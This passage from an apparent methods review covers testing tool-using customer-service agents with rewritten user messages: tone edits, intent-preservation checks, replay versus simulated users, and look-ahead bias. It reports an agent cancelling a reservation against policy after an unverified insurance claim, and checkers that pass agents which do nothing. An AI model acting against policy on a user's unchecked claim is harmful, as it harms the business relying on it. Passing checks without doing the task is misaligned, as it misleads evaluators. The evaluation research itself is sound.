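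Tone can change an agent's behaviour in ways that an outcome checker would miss. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) found that every model it tested apologised far more often to impatient users, but apologies don't change the database that the checker inspects.

A simulated customer's mood can lower the agent's score directly, as well as by changing how the agent behaves. *τ-Emotion-Bench* combines 22 emotions with levels of politeness, urgency and trust to make 594 conditions, and each simulated customer keeps one condition from start to finish. A dissatisfied customer can end the conversation early, which counts as a failure.

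### Impatient, vague and rambling users

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, built one of the broader recent sets of edits for tool-calling agents. They started with 234 tasks in 59 simulated environments, wrote a cooperative version of the user's messages for each task, and had a language model rewrite that version in six ways. A run succeeds only if the agent makes all the essential tool calls in a permitted order and leaves the environment in the right state. The table gives the average success rate of five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

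| Version of the user's messages | How the rewrite works | Success | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | None | 42.9% | |
| Goal switching | Weaves in unrelated side goals | 39.3% | 8.4% |
| Impatience and hostility | Adds impatience, blame or pressure | 38.1% | 11.1% |
| Information overload | Adds background and tangents | 35.9% | 16.3% |
| Contradictory constraints | Adds conditions that conflict | 33.7% | 21.5% |
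| Fabricated parameters | Mentions settings that don't exist | 31.8% | 25.9% |
| Underspecification | Drops details such as times, places or names | 23.5% | 45.2% |

Vagueness reduced the agent's performance about four times as much as impatience did. Part of that gap may come from the scoring. Yang and colleagues require that the agent can infer every dropped detail from the context, and they count heavy reliance on clarifying questions as a cause of failure. Another evaluator might consider some of those questions good service.

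The impatience row is the only one mainly about tone, and it combines several changes. If a rewrite adds impatience, blame and pressure at once, we can't tell which one the agent responded to. The effect is also modest for any one model. GPT-5.4 went from 103 successes out of 234 to 87, and some of that difference could be chance.

These edits cover all of the user's messages, an average of 1.69 per task, and the agent starts from the beginning each time. The results therefore give little idea of how an agent responds when a customer stops being polite partway through a conversation. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 real chatbot conversations, and 22.6% fell into one of the six categories. Vagueness was the most common and could appear at any stage, while hostility was rare and came mostly in later turns of long conversations. An impatient rewrite is therefore more realistic late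 in a conversation than in the opening message.

### Generating candidates and keeping the least similar

After choosing the turn, DIVERT gives a language model the conversation and the reason for the choice, and prompts it to write a new user message that keeps the intent but "challenges the agent in a new way". It sends the same request three times at temperature 0.7, so the three candidates differ only by chance.

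To pick one, it uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

sim(u′, u) = φ(u′) · φ(u) ÷ (‖φ(u′)‖ × ‖φ(u)‖)

φ(u) is the vector for message u. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products, and ‖φ(u)‖ is the vector's length. A result of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means the two are at right angles.

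Suppose each vector had only two numbers. The original message is (0.6, 0.8), and the candidates are (0.8, 0.6), (0.28, 0.96) and (1, 0). All four vectors have length 1, so the similarity is just the top of the fraction. For the first candidate, that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The similarities for the other two are about 0.94 and 0.60. DIVERT keeps the candidate with the lowest similarity, (1, 0). The similarities of real candidates are closer together. Over 4,500 of them, Nakash and colleagues report average similarities of 0.711 for the least similar of each three, 0.769 for the next and 0.817 for the most similar.

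They also continued 1,200 conversations from such candidates, and the order held. Less similar messages led to conversations less similar to the original, with averages of 0.743, 0.799 and 0.849. This is encouraging, but the comparison has no unedited branches. Two continuations of the same message would also differ, and without knowing by how much, we can't tell how much of the divergence comes from the edit.

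In the main example in the DIVERT paper, a customer wants to cancel a reservation, and the agent can't verify that they have insurance. In the original run, the agent escalates the case instead of cancelling. In the branch, the customer supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels even though the airline's record shows no insurance. This is a real failure that an airline would want to know about. But the new message adds a factual claim, so it tests whether the agent checks what customers tell it, and the result is not evidence that the agent is sensitive to phrasing.

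### Rules and minimal pairs

Rule-based edits are less varied but exactly repeatable. Zhang and Guo use three rules: one shuffles the statements that accompany a question but leaves the question in place, another turns the statements into a list, and a third inserts an irrelevant sentence from a fixed pool. Any choice within a rule, such as which sentence to insert, depends on a hash of the original text, so anyone who runs the program on the same text gets the same edit. People can also reuse a model-written rewrite if its text is stored, but they can apply a rule unchanged to new conversations.

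Zhang and Guo then check that all numbers, currency and unit symbols, question words and question marks are still in the message. The check is quick but can miss errors. For example, "Try the 9:10 first. If that is full, take the 15:30" passes with its sentences swapped, although "that" no longer refers to anything. Rules also have trouble with tone and with messages as short as turn 3, which has only one clause to shuffle. A program can append "This is taking forever." to any message, but the complaint will sometimes come right after the agent's greeting, where it makes no sense.

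A minimal pair changes one feature and leaves everything else alone, as Siyan and colleagues did with messages from their Othello players. This makes the result much easier to interpret, but it is harder than it sounds. The impatient version of turn 3 doesn't form a minimal pair with the original, because it adds a complaint, drops "please" and grows from 27 characters to 43. To separate these changes, an evaluator could also run "The morning flight." and "The morning flight. I'm at home today." Comparing the first with the original shows the effect of dropping "please". The second adds a sentence with as many words as the complaint, so comparing it with the impatient version shows whether the agent reacts to the complaint or to any extra sentence.

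*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) edits a user's request to include a wrong value that the user later corrects. A language model accepts an edit only if it replaces a single value in the original. It rejects edits that add or delete material, such as turning "48" into "48 of her closest friends". The new value's length must also stay within a set ratio of the old one's. These edits change the request on purpose, but the rules would suit other edits as well.

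### Why embedding distance is a poor measure of an edit

DIVERT reasonably uses low similarity to get variety, but similarity doesn't reliably measure how much the request has changed. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that similarity scores mostly reflect topic and tend to miss negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave a higher similarity, 0.98. The weakness is general, although the exact numbers don't carry over to DIVERT, which uses a different embedding model.

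In the booking example, "Not the morning flight, please" could therefore score as more similar to the original than a chatty message that asks for the same flight. Choosing the replacement with the lowest similarity would then favour the chatty one. A minimum similarity meant to keep the task the same could let the negation through. Experimenters need to check separately whether the customer still wants the same thing.

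Distance partly predicts the effect on the model. *Same Question, Different Words* took the worst paraphrase of each question and found a rank correlation of 0.36 between its distance from the original and the loss in performance. Distance can therefore help in searching for bad cases, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace running the branches.

### Matching edits for size and length

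If impatient rewrites are longer than polite ones, a difference in the agent's behaviour may come from the length. The same problem can affect any comparison between types of edit. Zhang and Guo measured the size of their edits by normalised edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to the length of the text. Paraphrases averaged 0.480 and format changes only 0.078, so a raw comparison of their effects would partly reflect the size of the edits.

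They solved this by sorting all the edits for a given agent and task set into ten bins by edit distance, then keeping equal numbers of each class from every bin. If a bin held 12 changes of wording and 5 changes of presentation, they would keep 5 of each. They repeated the analysis with word overlap, embedding distance and change in length as the measure of edit size. Using several measures is sensible because each misses some differences between messages. Their main comparison came out much the same on all four measures.

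The length of the replacement sometimes doesn't matter. Li and colleagues worried that replacing a long reply with "Acknowledged" helped only because it shortened the conversation, so they also tried repeating the word to match the original reply's word count. On 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. They  replaced a model's own replies, however, and padding a replacement user message to the original's length could well have a different effect.

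A more thorough control is to reword the message without changing its tone. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), which studies agents in social-deduction games, specifies a paraphrase that rewords every clause but keeps the sentence length, vocabulary difficulty, politeness and degree of certainty the same. Suppose the booking agent skips the confirmation in 10% of branches with the original message, 30% with a neutral paraphrase and 45% with an impatient version of the same size. The total shift is still 35 points, but rewording alone accounts for 20 of them, and only the other 15 are due to impatience.

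The replacement should also be a message a user might plausibly send. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,000 real agent sessions and found that users explicitly asked for corrections in 38.7% of the sessions with more than one user message, often just after the agent had used a tool. Follow-up messages were nearly always under 1,500 characters, and the researchers flag any longer message from a simulated user as a sign that the simulated user may have started doing the agent's job. A sensible limit would be far lower for a customer who has been writing in four-word sentences.

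Matching edits for size rules out one alternative explanation, but edits of the same size can still differ in importance. When Xu and colleagues changed the tools instead of the user's message, rewriting a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran without an error, so the agent had no sign that the description was wrong.

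## Checking that the user still wants the same thing

Two messages can match in length and vocabulary and still ask for different things. Comparing edited with unedited branches only makes sense with intent preservation, which means the rewritten message leaves the user's task, and therefore the correct outcome, unchanged.

Suppose the model that rewrites turn 3 of the invented booking replaces "The morning flight, please" with "Just give me the cheaper one, I'm fed up." The agent books the 15:30 at no extra charge, which is what the customer now wants. But the outcome checker still compares the database with the original answer, a seat on the 9:10 and a $40 charge, so it fails this run and would pass one in which the agent ignored the new message and booked the 9:10.

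A few such edits can produce a false result. Suppose an agent reaches the right booking in 80% of branches no matter how the customer speaks. If 6% of the rewrites change the task and the agent follows them, its measured success falls to 0.94 × 80%, or 75.2%. That drop of 4.8 points is as large as the one Yang and colleagues measured for impatient and hostile users, even though this agent doesn't react to tone. Faulty edits can also hide a real effect. If impatience makes the agent careless, but some of the impatient rewrites also answer its next question in advance, the two effects may cancel out.

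Something similar has happened in robotics, where some benchmarks use a language model to vary the wording of instructions. *Faster and Better?* (2026) describes a task with the instruction to grab a red block with the left arm. In the demonstrations, the left arm also passes the block to the right arm, which puts it on a pad. A robot that only grabbed the block would have followed the instruction without finishing the demonstrated task.

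### Goal, facts and manner

Rewriting a user's message can change the goal, the facts and constraints, or the manner of speaking. The goal is what the user wants done, such as moving the flight to Saturday. The facts and constraints include the booking reference, the $50 limit and anything else the user says about the situation. Manner is whether the user is polite, curt, rambling or hesitant, and a study of tone should change only this.

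A practical test is whether the same final state would still be correct. The impatient version of turn 3 passes. "The morning flight, if it's nonstop" may not pass, since the right booking now depends on the timetable. Zhang and Guo use a version of this test for maths and research questions, in which a judge model accepts a paraphrase only if correct solutions to both wordings give the same answer.

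Whoever applies the test needs to know the company's policy, because a rewrite meant to change only the user's manner can add a fact that matters. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the τ-bench airline policy clause by clause. Under that policy, if a customer complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel the reservation, the agent can offer a certificate for $50 per passenger, provided the customer is a silver or gold member, has travel insurance or flies business. An impatient rewrite that said "First you delay my flight, now this" could make a gold member eligible. The agent might then correctly offer a certificate that the original task didn't call for.

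The final-state test doesn't cover the steps before the final state. The vague "The Saturday one, please" passes, although the agent should now ask a question before going on. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) scores rewrites by their effect on the correct tool call. On its scale of 1 to 5, a rewrite gets a 4 if it loses some wording but the correct call stays the same, and a 3 if a detail has become ambiguous. This stricter test is better when the evaluator measures individual actions, such as changing a booking without a clear yes.

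Tasks in which the agent should refuse are a bigger problem. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench and found 24, all from the airline, in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database. Any other request the agent should refuse has the same correct final state. If a rewrite replaced a forbidden cancellation with a request to add a forbidden extra passenger, it would pass the final-state test even though the customer now wants something else, so the evaluator also has to compare the goals directly.

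### The insurance number in DIVERT

DIVERT's example of the customer who wants to cancel a reservation also involves a refusal. The policy permits a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, it is a business flight, or the customer's travel insurance covers the reason for cancelling. As Cao points out, the policy includes a warning that the software doesn't check these conditions, so the agent is the only safeguard. In the original run, the agent can't verify any insurance and rightly leaves the reservation in place.

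The agent cancels once the rewritten message supplies a confirmation number, even though the airline's record shows no insurance. Nakash and colleagues count this as a new failure.

There is a good case for counting this edit. The customer still wants to cancel, and the reservation should stay in place in both versions, so it passes the final-state test. Real customers say things that aren't true, by mistake or on purpose. The airline tasks already include a customer who says someone told her she didn't need insurance and another who claims the airline has approved the cancellation. *PAAC* (2026) includes a run in which the customer believes the booking included insurance when the record shows it didn't. An airline would want its agent to trust the record in all of these cases.

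The objection is that the rewrite gives the agent new evidence. A confirmation number is a reason, even if a bad one, to believe that the customer has insurance, and the original message contained no such reason. The rewriting model's prompt has no instruction against inventing facts. Because the rewrite added a new claim as well as changing the wording, we can't separate the effects of the two from this result.

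An evaluator could separate them with four messages:

| | Calm | Impatient |
|---|---|---|
| No number | "I do have insurance." | "I do have insurance. How often must I say it?" |
| With a number | "I do have insurance, number 48213." | "I do have insurance, number 48213. How often must I say it?" |

If the agent cancels far more often in the bottom row, the change in the number caused the increase. A difference between the columns would be an effect of tone.

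False claims are worth testing, but each should be a separate task with its own correct answer. *PolicyBank* (2026) handles its airline variants this way. In one, the customer says there were three passengers on a delayed flight when there was only one. The passenger count affects the compensation, so the variant has its own specification and ground truth.

### What DIVERT's intent check measured

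Nakash and colleagues checked afterwards whether their rewritten messages still fitted the task. They checked only the airline tasks, because the other domains have no written purpose for each task. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at temperature 0. It received the task's purpose and one user message, either original or rewritten, and answered yes or no to whether the message was an attempt to achieve the same core goal. The instructions were lenient, in that the judge was to ignore wording and style and answer no only if the message clearly changed, contradicted or was unrelated to the goal.

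By this measure, the original messages missed the intent in 207 cases (28.12%) and the rewritten ones in 186 (25.27%). Both percentages imply about 736 cases, but the appendix gives 700. With 700 cases, the rates would be 29.6% and 26.6%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the comparison. Nakash and colleagues conclude that their rewriting doesn't weaken alignment with the task and slightly improves it.

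The results don't support this. A 28% rate is strangely high for messages that nobody had edited. Some of those misses may be real, because simulators do drift from their instructions. But the judge had no access to the conversation, and many ordinary replies, such as "Yes, go ahead", make no sense without it.

The written purposes probably make this worse, because they describe what the task tests rather than what the customer wants. One reads, "Test that agent does not change the number of passenger for a flight." A customer who asks to add a passenger is playing the part correctly, but a judge could easily decide that the request goes against that purpose.

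A rewrite could therefore lower the miss rate just by repeating the goal. "Yes, go ahead and cancel it, I've waited long enough" gives the judge much more evidence of the goal than "Yes, go ahead", even though both mean the same thing in context. The insurance message would probably pass too, because the customer is still trying to cancel. The judge's instructions don't mention new facts, so the check isn't designed to catch the main problem with the paper's example.

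We also can't tell from the two totals what happened to individual messages. The important number is how many rewrites missed the intent when the original had kept it. It could be anywhere from zero, if the original had also missed the intent in all 186 cases, to 186, or a quarter of all edits, if the original had kept it in every case. The apparent improvement of 2.85 points could also be due to chance. Its standard error would be about 2.3 points if the cases were independent, but they aren't fully independent because they come from repeated runs of 50 tasks.

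Nakash and colleagues ran the check after the experiment and kept the branches from all 186 flagged rewrites, so any failures that followed from those rewrites count towards DIVERT's results. This matters more for measuring how much an agent depends on wording than for finding failures.

### How often rewriting changes the meaning

Studies in which people compared rewrites with the originals suggest that a well-chosen model keeps the meaning about 95% of the time. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a model rewrote real chatbot prompts in styles associated with women or men. At least two of three annotators judged the task unchanged in 57 of 60 pairs (95%), though with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 98%. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that the meaning was kept in 319 of 328 pairs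 of agent instructions (97.3%), covering 29 types of paraphrase.

Other models do much worse. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of automatically generated science questions, used three models to make its stiff template questions sound natural. Its creators then checked 50 paraphrases from each model by hand.

| Rewriting model | Same meaning | Unambiguous | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% |
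| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 78% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% |

The largest of the three models did worst. Nearly all of its paraphrases were fluent, so someone skimming them would have noticed little wrong.

Changing a message's style may be harder than simply paraphrasing it. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), models rewrote user messages in the voices of invented people, and 96.6% of the rewrites kept the request. The smaller of the two rewriting models scored 4.9 points lower than the larger one, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of preserving a complex request in an informal voice. DIVERT's prompt requires the message to challenge the agent as well as use a new voice, so its rate of faulty edits could well be higher than in any of these studies.

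It is less clear how well a language model can find the faulty rewrites. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge checked 2,400 altered test questions and found only five whose original answer might no longer hold. It agreed with human annotators 94% of the time. But the judge flagged so few questions that, if the annotators saw a similar mix, most of the 6% disagreement must have come from questions that they rejected and the judge approved.

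Raw agreement is a poor measure when nearly every item passes. Two judges who each approved 97% of rewrites at random would agree on about 94% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa would be 0 for the two random judges and 1 for perfect agreement. When Zhang and Guo had a second model review 1,486 of their first judge's decisions, kappa was only 0.50.

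*SPARTA* (2025) reports that language models often accept paraphrases that have become far too long or read like riddles. Its remedies include a more precise prompt and accepting only paraphrases with the top score. Judges can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools, by giving it correct answers in new words, and it rejected 47 across 500 tasks. When they submitted identical input twice at temperature 0, the verdict changed on 72 tasks. That judge compares an agent's answer with a list of facts, not one user message with another, but the changed verdicts are still a reason not to rely on a single one.

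### A stronger check

A better procedure starts with a written list of what must stay the same. For turn 3, the list would include the 9:10 flight, the Saturday date, the extra cost, and the fact that the customer has not yet agreed to pay it. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites requests to email assistants, holds fixed the requested action, the supporting evidence, all names, numbers and dates, and the expected outcome. A program first checks that every number and every protected string, such as an email address, is still there. This check is easy to run and catches many errors, but it would miss a change from "The 9:10" to "Not the 9:10" because both contain the same number.

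The list should also rule out additions. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) has a good rule for frustrated rewrites, which must keep every number, option and constraint, add no facts, and express frustration without insults, threats or deadlines. The ban on deadlines is sensible because "I need this in five minutes" adds a constraint as well as showing impatience. Three reviewers independently applied the rules to 353 rewrites, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.79. *UserSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents with simulated users, limits what the user may state to a fixed pool of information. A rule like that would have excluded the insurance number unless the customer's instructions already contained it.

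The next step is a paired judgement. The judge should see the policy, the customer's instructions, the whole conversation up to the edit point, and both messages in random order, without being told which is the original. Separate questions are better than one general question about intent:

- Does the customer want the same thing?
- Does either message state a fact or condition that the other doesn't?
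- Does either message give a consent that the other withholds?
- Is the agent's correct next step the same?
- Is the correct final state the same?

The evaluator can run the judge again with the messages in the opposite order, and add a second judge. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tries a filter that keeps a paraphrase only if all its judges find the two versions equivalent. Judges with similar training may still miss the same errors, so it helps to include some faulty edits, such as one that swaps the 9:10 for the 15:30 and one that invents a confirmation number, and count how many the judge catches. Pairs of identical messages would show how often the judge reports a difference where there is none. This control would have helped to explain DIVERT's 28%.

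Chen and colleagues used a judge to check whether each rewrite requested exactly the same information as the original. Two of them also labelled 120 rewrites by hand and agreed on every intent label. As a control, they made plain rewrites with no marked style. On ToolTalk, a benchmark of conversations that require tool calls, indirect requests reduced success by 22.4 points, while plain, direct rewrites reduced it by only 2.0. Rewriting alone therefore accounts for little of the drop. But an indirect request may still change the correct next step. If a customer writes "I wonder whether the morning flight would suit me", a careful agent might ask before booking anything.

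People should check a random sample before they know how the agent behaved. If someone checks only the branches where the agent failed and removes those with doubtful edits, the agent will look better than it is, because equally doubtful edits remain among its successes. The annotators for the 328 agent instructions finished before any agent ran. The sample also needs to be large enough, because even if 120 checked rewrites contain no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 2.5%. When reviewers find a faulty message in *UserSWE*, they change the rule or prompt that produced it and generate the messages again, so that one correction also improves later messages. The whole review took 50 hours.

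The evaluator should also run a reference solution against the outcome checker. Someone who hasn't seen the original solution should work out the correct remaining actions from the edited conversation and the policy, and the evaluator should then run those actions from the snapshot. If the checker rejects the result, either the edit changed the task or the task was already faulty. Re-running the original solution proves little, because a checker that looks only at the database will accept it regardless of the customer's new message.

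The checker should reject a slightly wrong solution, such as booking the 15:30. Zhang and colleagues built such solutions for their 146 tasks by leaving out a required step or getting one detail wrong. In 33 tasks the checker accepted at least one, and on average it caught only 53% of the wrong solutions for those tasks. In 23 of the 24 airline tasks that require no database change, it gave full marks to a run that did nothing. An agent that gave up on a rude customer would pass these tasks, so they are little use for detecting an effect of tone unless the evaluator also checks what the agent said.

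These checks often turn up errors in the original tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* validated its reference solutions by replaying them, then reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) wrote lists of required and forbidden outcomes for simulated conversations, and human auditors found 87 of 100 specifications sound on all three of their criteria.

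A task may also have no single correct outcome to preserve. Cao found that ambiguities in the policy affected 7 of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. For example, basic economy customers can't change flights but can upgrade their cabin, and the policy doesn't say whether they can change flights after upgrading. A rewrite might move an agent from one reasonable interpretation to the other, and the checker would pass or fail the result depending on which one the task's author intended. The later τ³-bench revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged, and two tasks that depend on the upgrade rule now have opposite correct answers.

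Some edits will remain doubtful after all these checks. Cao recommends reporting scores separately for tasks with and without policy ambiguities, and the same approach works for edits. Suppose an evaluator has 200 edits, of which 170 are clearly sound and shift the agent's behaviour by 5 points on average, while the other 30 are doubtful and shift it by 45. The average over all 200 is 11 points, so more than half of the apparent effect comes from edits that may have changed the task. Reporting only the 5 points could also mislead, because the sound edits may be milder than the doubtful ones. The evaluator should therefore report both figures, along with the number of doubtful edits of each type.

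## Deciding what the user says after the changed message

Even if a rewritten message passes all of these checks, the user's next recorded reply may not fit what the agent now says.

Suppose turn 4 of the invented booking reads "Yes, that one," in reply to the agent's offer of the 9:10 for $40. After the impatient turn 3, the agent sometimes tries to save time by offering the 15:30 at no extra charge. If the evaluator then inserts the recorded reply, the customer accepts a flight they never wanted. Having received a clear yes, the agent books the 15:30, and the outcome checker fails the run.

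The evaluator can stop each branch after the agent's next reply, replay the recorded user messages regardless of what the agent says, or have a user simulator respond to the agent. These designs measure different things. Suppose the agent offers the 15:30 in 30% of edited branches and 5% of unedited ones, and makes no other mistakes. Suppose also that a real customer who was offered the 15:30 would object and get the 9:10 in four cases out of five.

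| Design | What the evaluator counts | Edited | Unedited | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the next reply | Offers of the 15:30 | 30% | 5% | 25 |
| Replay "Yes, that one" | Final bookings on the 15:30 | 30% | 5% | 25 |
| Simulator that objects as often as real customers | Final bookings on the 15:30 | 6% | 1% | 5 |
| Simulator that objects only 40% of the time | Final bookings on the 15:30 | 18% | 3% | 15 |

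The overly agreeable simulator makes the measured effect on bookings three times the true effect, even though it behaves the same way in both sets of branches. Using one simulator for both sets is necessary, but it doesn't make the simulator's errors cancel out.

### Stopping after the agent's next reply

Stopping after the agent's next reply measures the immediate effect of the edit. That reply should include every tool call the agent makes before the user's next turn. Siyan and colleagues used this design for their Othello messages. It takes little compute, and simulator errors can't affect the result because the user never speaks again.

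It is also enough to answer the original question about turn 3. An agent that changes the booking without waiting for a yes does so before the customer's next message, so the evaluator can count these lapses without writing a turn 4.

The design can't show how the conversation ends. Most of the 15:30 offers above would do no lasting harm, because the customer would object. Other replies, such as a summary that leaves out the $40 charge, look harmless but cause trouble later.

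### Replaying the recorded messages

Replay measures the effect of the edit while holding the user's later messages fixed, as Li and colleagues did when they replaced a model's earlier replies. It is repeatable, and if the recorded user was a real person, the later messages are real too. But it leaves out every effect that passes through the user's reactions. For example, it can't show whether a brusque reply would make a customer hang up or a confusing one would prompt a correction.

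Let Y be the outcome, u and u′ the original and rewritten messages, and m the recorded messages that follow. M and M′ are the messages a user would write in response to the agent in the unedited and edited branches. The average shifts are then:

Replay: E[Y(u′, m)] − E[Y(u, m)]

Responsive user: E[Y(u′, M′)] − E[Y(u, M)]

Replayed replies also usually fit the unedited branches better, because they were recorded in a conversation with the original message. This can distort the result in either direction. "Yes, that one" turns a bad offer into a bad booking, which exaggerates the shift. If the recorded reply had been "Yes, the 9:10 for $40," it would have accidentally corrected the agent's mistake and hidden part of the shift.

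In TurnFlow, a benchmark of advice conversations in which the user's requirements change along the way, Chen and colleagues tested how often replaying recorded user messages makes a conversation's result match that of the conversation they came from. They took scenarios in which one model passed and another failed, each talking to a simulated user that responded to it, and reran each model with the user messages from the other's conversation. When the failing model received the user messages from the passing model's conversation, 45.8% of the failures became passes. The reverse swap turned 54.2% of the passes into failures. When a model received the user messages from its own earlier run, the verdict changed in only 3.6% of cases.

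An edited branch also receives messages from an earlier run, but that run used the same model, so the pull should be weaker than when the messages come from a different model's run. The pull will probably grow as the edited conversation moves further from the recording.

Average scores can conceal this problem because different designs can produce similar averages. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 35.0% with replayed messages, 36.5% with a responsive simulator, and 32.5% when only the reply to the last message of a fixed conversation was scored. A script that recited the required information from templates gave 43.5%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the script stating everything more clearly than a simulated user would.

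### Letting a simulator answer

A simulator lets the evaluator measure the whole effect of the edit, including any effect through the user's reactions, but the simulator's errors also affect the measurement.

After the evaluator restores the simulator's state and inserts the impatient turn 3, the simulator will probably stay impatient, because that message is now part of its history. Real customers may do this too, but the experiment then measures the effect of a customer becoming impatient rather than the effect of one impatient message. To measure the effect of the message alone, the evaluator can instruct the simulator, in both sets of branches, to return to the customer's earlier manner from turn 4 onward.

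How much freedom the simulator has also matters. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of controlling the same model on 40 scenarios. People checked whether each simulated user had disclosed the necessary facts, avoided contradictions and reached the final question the scenario was meant to test.

| How the simulator decides what to say | Faithful conversations |
|---|---|
| It receives the whole scenario and paces itself | 3 of 40 |
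| It follows instructions written in advance for each turn | 14 of 40 |
| It chooses each action by fixed rules, based on the agent's last reply | 35 of 40 |

In one scenario, a parent has 500 yuan for a children's camp that must not clash with Saturday swimming lessons. The unguided simulator moved the swimming lesson and raised the budget, which removed the conflict. The simulator with instructions for each turn said that only one camp was suitable, then asked for a different one.

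The rule-based simulator, BRIDGE, works in three steps. A language model reads the agent's reply and records what the agent did, what it asked and what is still missing. Ordinary code then picks the user's next action from a fixed order of priorities, such as correcting an error or supplying a fact. Finally, a language model puts that action into words. This design suits comparing edited with unedited branches because two replies with the same consequences for the user get the same reaction, whatever their wording. The evaluator can also inspect the rules. However, the comparison rewarded keeping to a scenario, which differs from behaving like a real customer, and fixed rules can't cover everything a customer might do.

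### Look-ahead bias

Giving a simulator a summary of the recorded conversation to make it more realistic introduces bias if the summary includes the ending. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem, which it calls look-ahead bias. The ending, which should depend on the agent's actions, instead determines the messages that come before it. For example, a customer who ended up frustrated may have been frustrated by the original agent. If the simulator has to reproduce that ending with a new and better agent, it will complain however well the agent does.

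Their simplest example is a shopping assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the poor one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. Researchers label each conversation with its outcome and train a simulator to produce the customer's messages from the label. They then test a new assistant that always recommends the good item, so its true success rate is 80%. The simulator still draws "purchase" labels at the old rate, so the measured rate is 50%.

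The bias at each turn is a ratio:

P(z | h, u) ÷ P(z | h, u, a)

Here z is the label, h the conversation so far, u the user's latest message and a the agent's reply. Both probabilities come from conversations with the old agent. For a purchase after the good recommendation, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, so such conversations occur only 62.5% as often as they should. Over several turns, the ratios multiply. Each ratio equals 1 if the agent's actions don't affect the label, as when the label is a trait the user had before the conversation began.

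A second result concerns variance. An evaluator might hope to correct the simulated conversations afterwards by giving more weight to those that real users would be more likely to produce. The weight for a conversation is the product, over its turns, of the true probability of each user message divided by its simulated probability. Suppose this ratio has a variance of at least η at every turn. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the variance of the weight after T turns is then at least

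(1 + η)ᵀ − 1

They calculate the variance for one turn of an invented case in which customers make request A or B equally often. The old agent succeeds on 100% of A requests and 50% of B requests. A stricter new agent succeeds on 50% and 10%. A simulator trained on the old conversations and told to produce a successful conversation opens with A two-thirds of the time, but A's share of the new agent's real successes is five-sixths. Dividing the new agent's shares by the simulator's gives ratios of 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, with a variance of 0.125.

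If every turn contributed that much, the variance of the weights would be at least 2.2 after 10 turns and 9.5 after 20. The weights average 1, so by then a few conversations would dominate the corrected result. More natural writing wouldn't help, because the mismatch comes from the label.

Tennenholtz and colleagues looked for signs of this in conversations between simulated shoppers and shoe-shopping assistants that were not used in the simulators' training. They measured the variance of the user's total word count, as a rough stand-in for the weights. For simulators given a label for the whole conversation, the variance was 1.76 times that of real shoppers in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in conversations of six turns or more. For simulators that updated the user's state at each turn and also received the assistant's instructions, the ratio stayed between 0.99 and 1.07.

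To test an agent with difficult customers, one group of researchers recommends setting the user's initial mood and the rules for how it changes before the conversation starts. For example, a low-patience customer might become annoyed whenever the agent misunderstands twice, but stay calm otherwise. The researchers ran 500 conversations per assistant and recorded how often the user became frustrated.

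| Shopping assistant | Real shoppers | Simulator told to end frustrated | Low-patience simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and long-winded | 13.4% | 77.4% | 38.6% |
| Sympathetic | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% |
| Extremely brief | 11.9% | 75.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic and rambling | 8.9% | 75.2% | 14.6% |

Only the low-patience simulator shows that some assistants handle an irritable customer much better than others. We can't tell whether its rates are realistic, because the real shoppers weren't selected for impatience. Encouragingly, a version with average patience produced rates within 5 points of the real shoppers' rates for every assistant.

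The proofs are about trained simulators, but the same reasoning applies to a written instruction sheet. An instruction such as "You complain, then accept the 9:10" fixes the ending, so the edited and unedited branches would tend towards the same one, and the evaluator could miss a real effect of tone. An instruction such as "You want the 9:10, will pay up to $50, and get annoyed if you have to repeat yourself" leaves the ending open.

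### Faults that tests of simulators miss

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked whether existing tests of user simulators catch bad ones. They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents to make apps, documents and other files. A language model extracted a profile of each user, and a simulator with that profile then worked with a new agent. For each session, they compared a normal simulator with one they had deliberately made faulty, and counted the fault as caught if a test reliably gave the faulty version a lower score.

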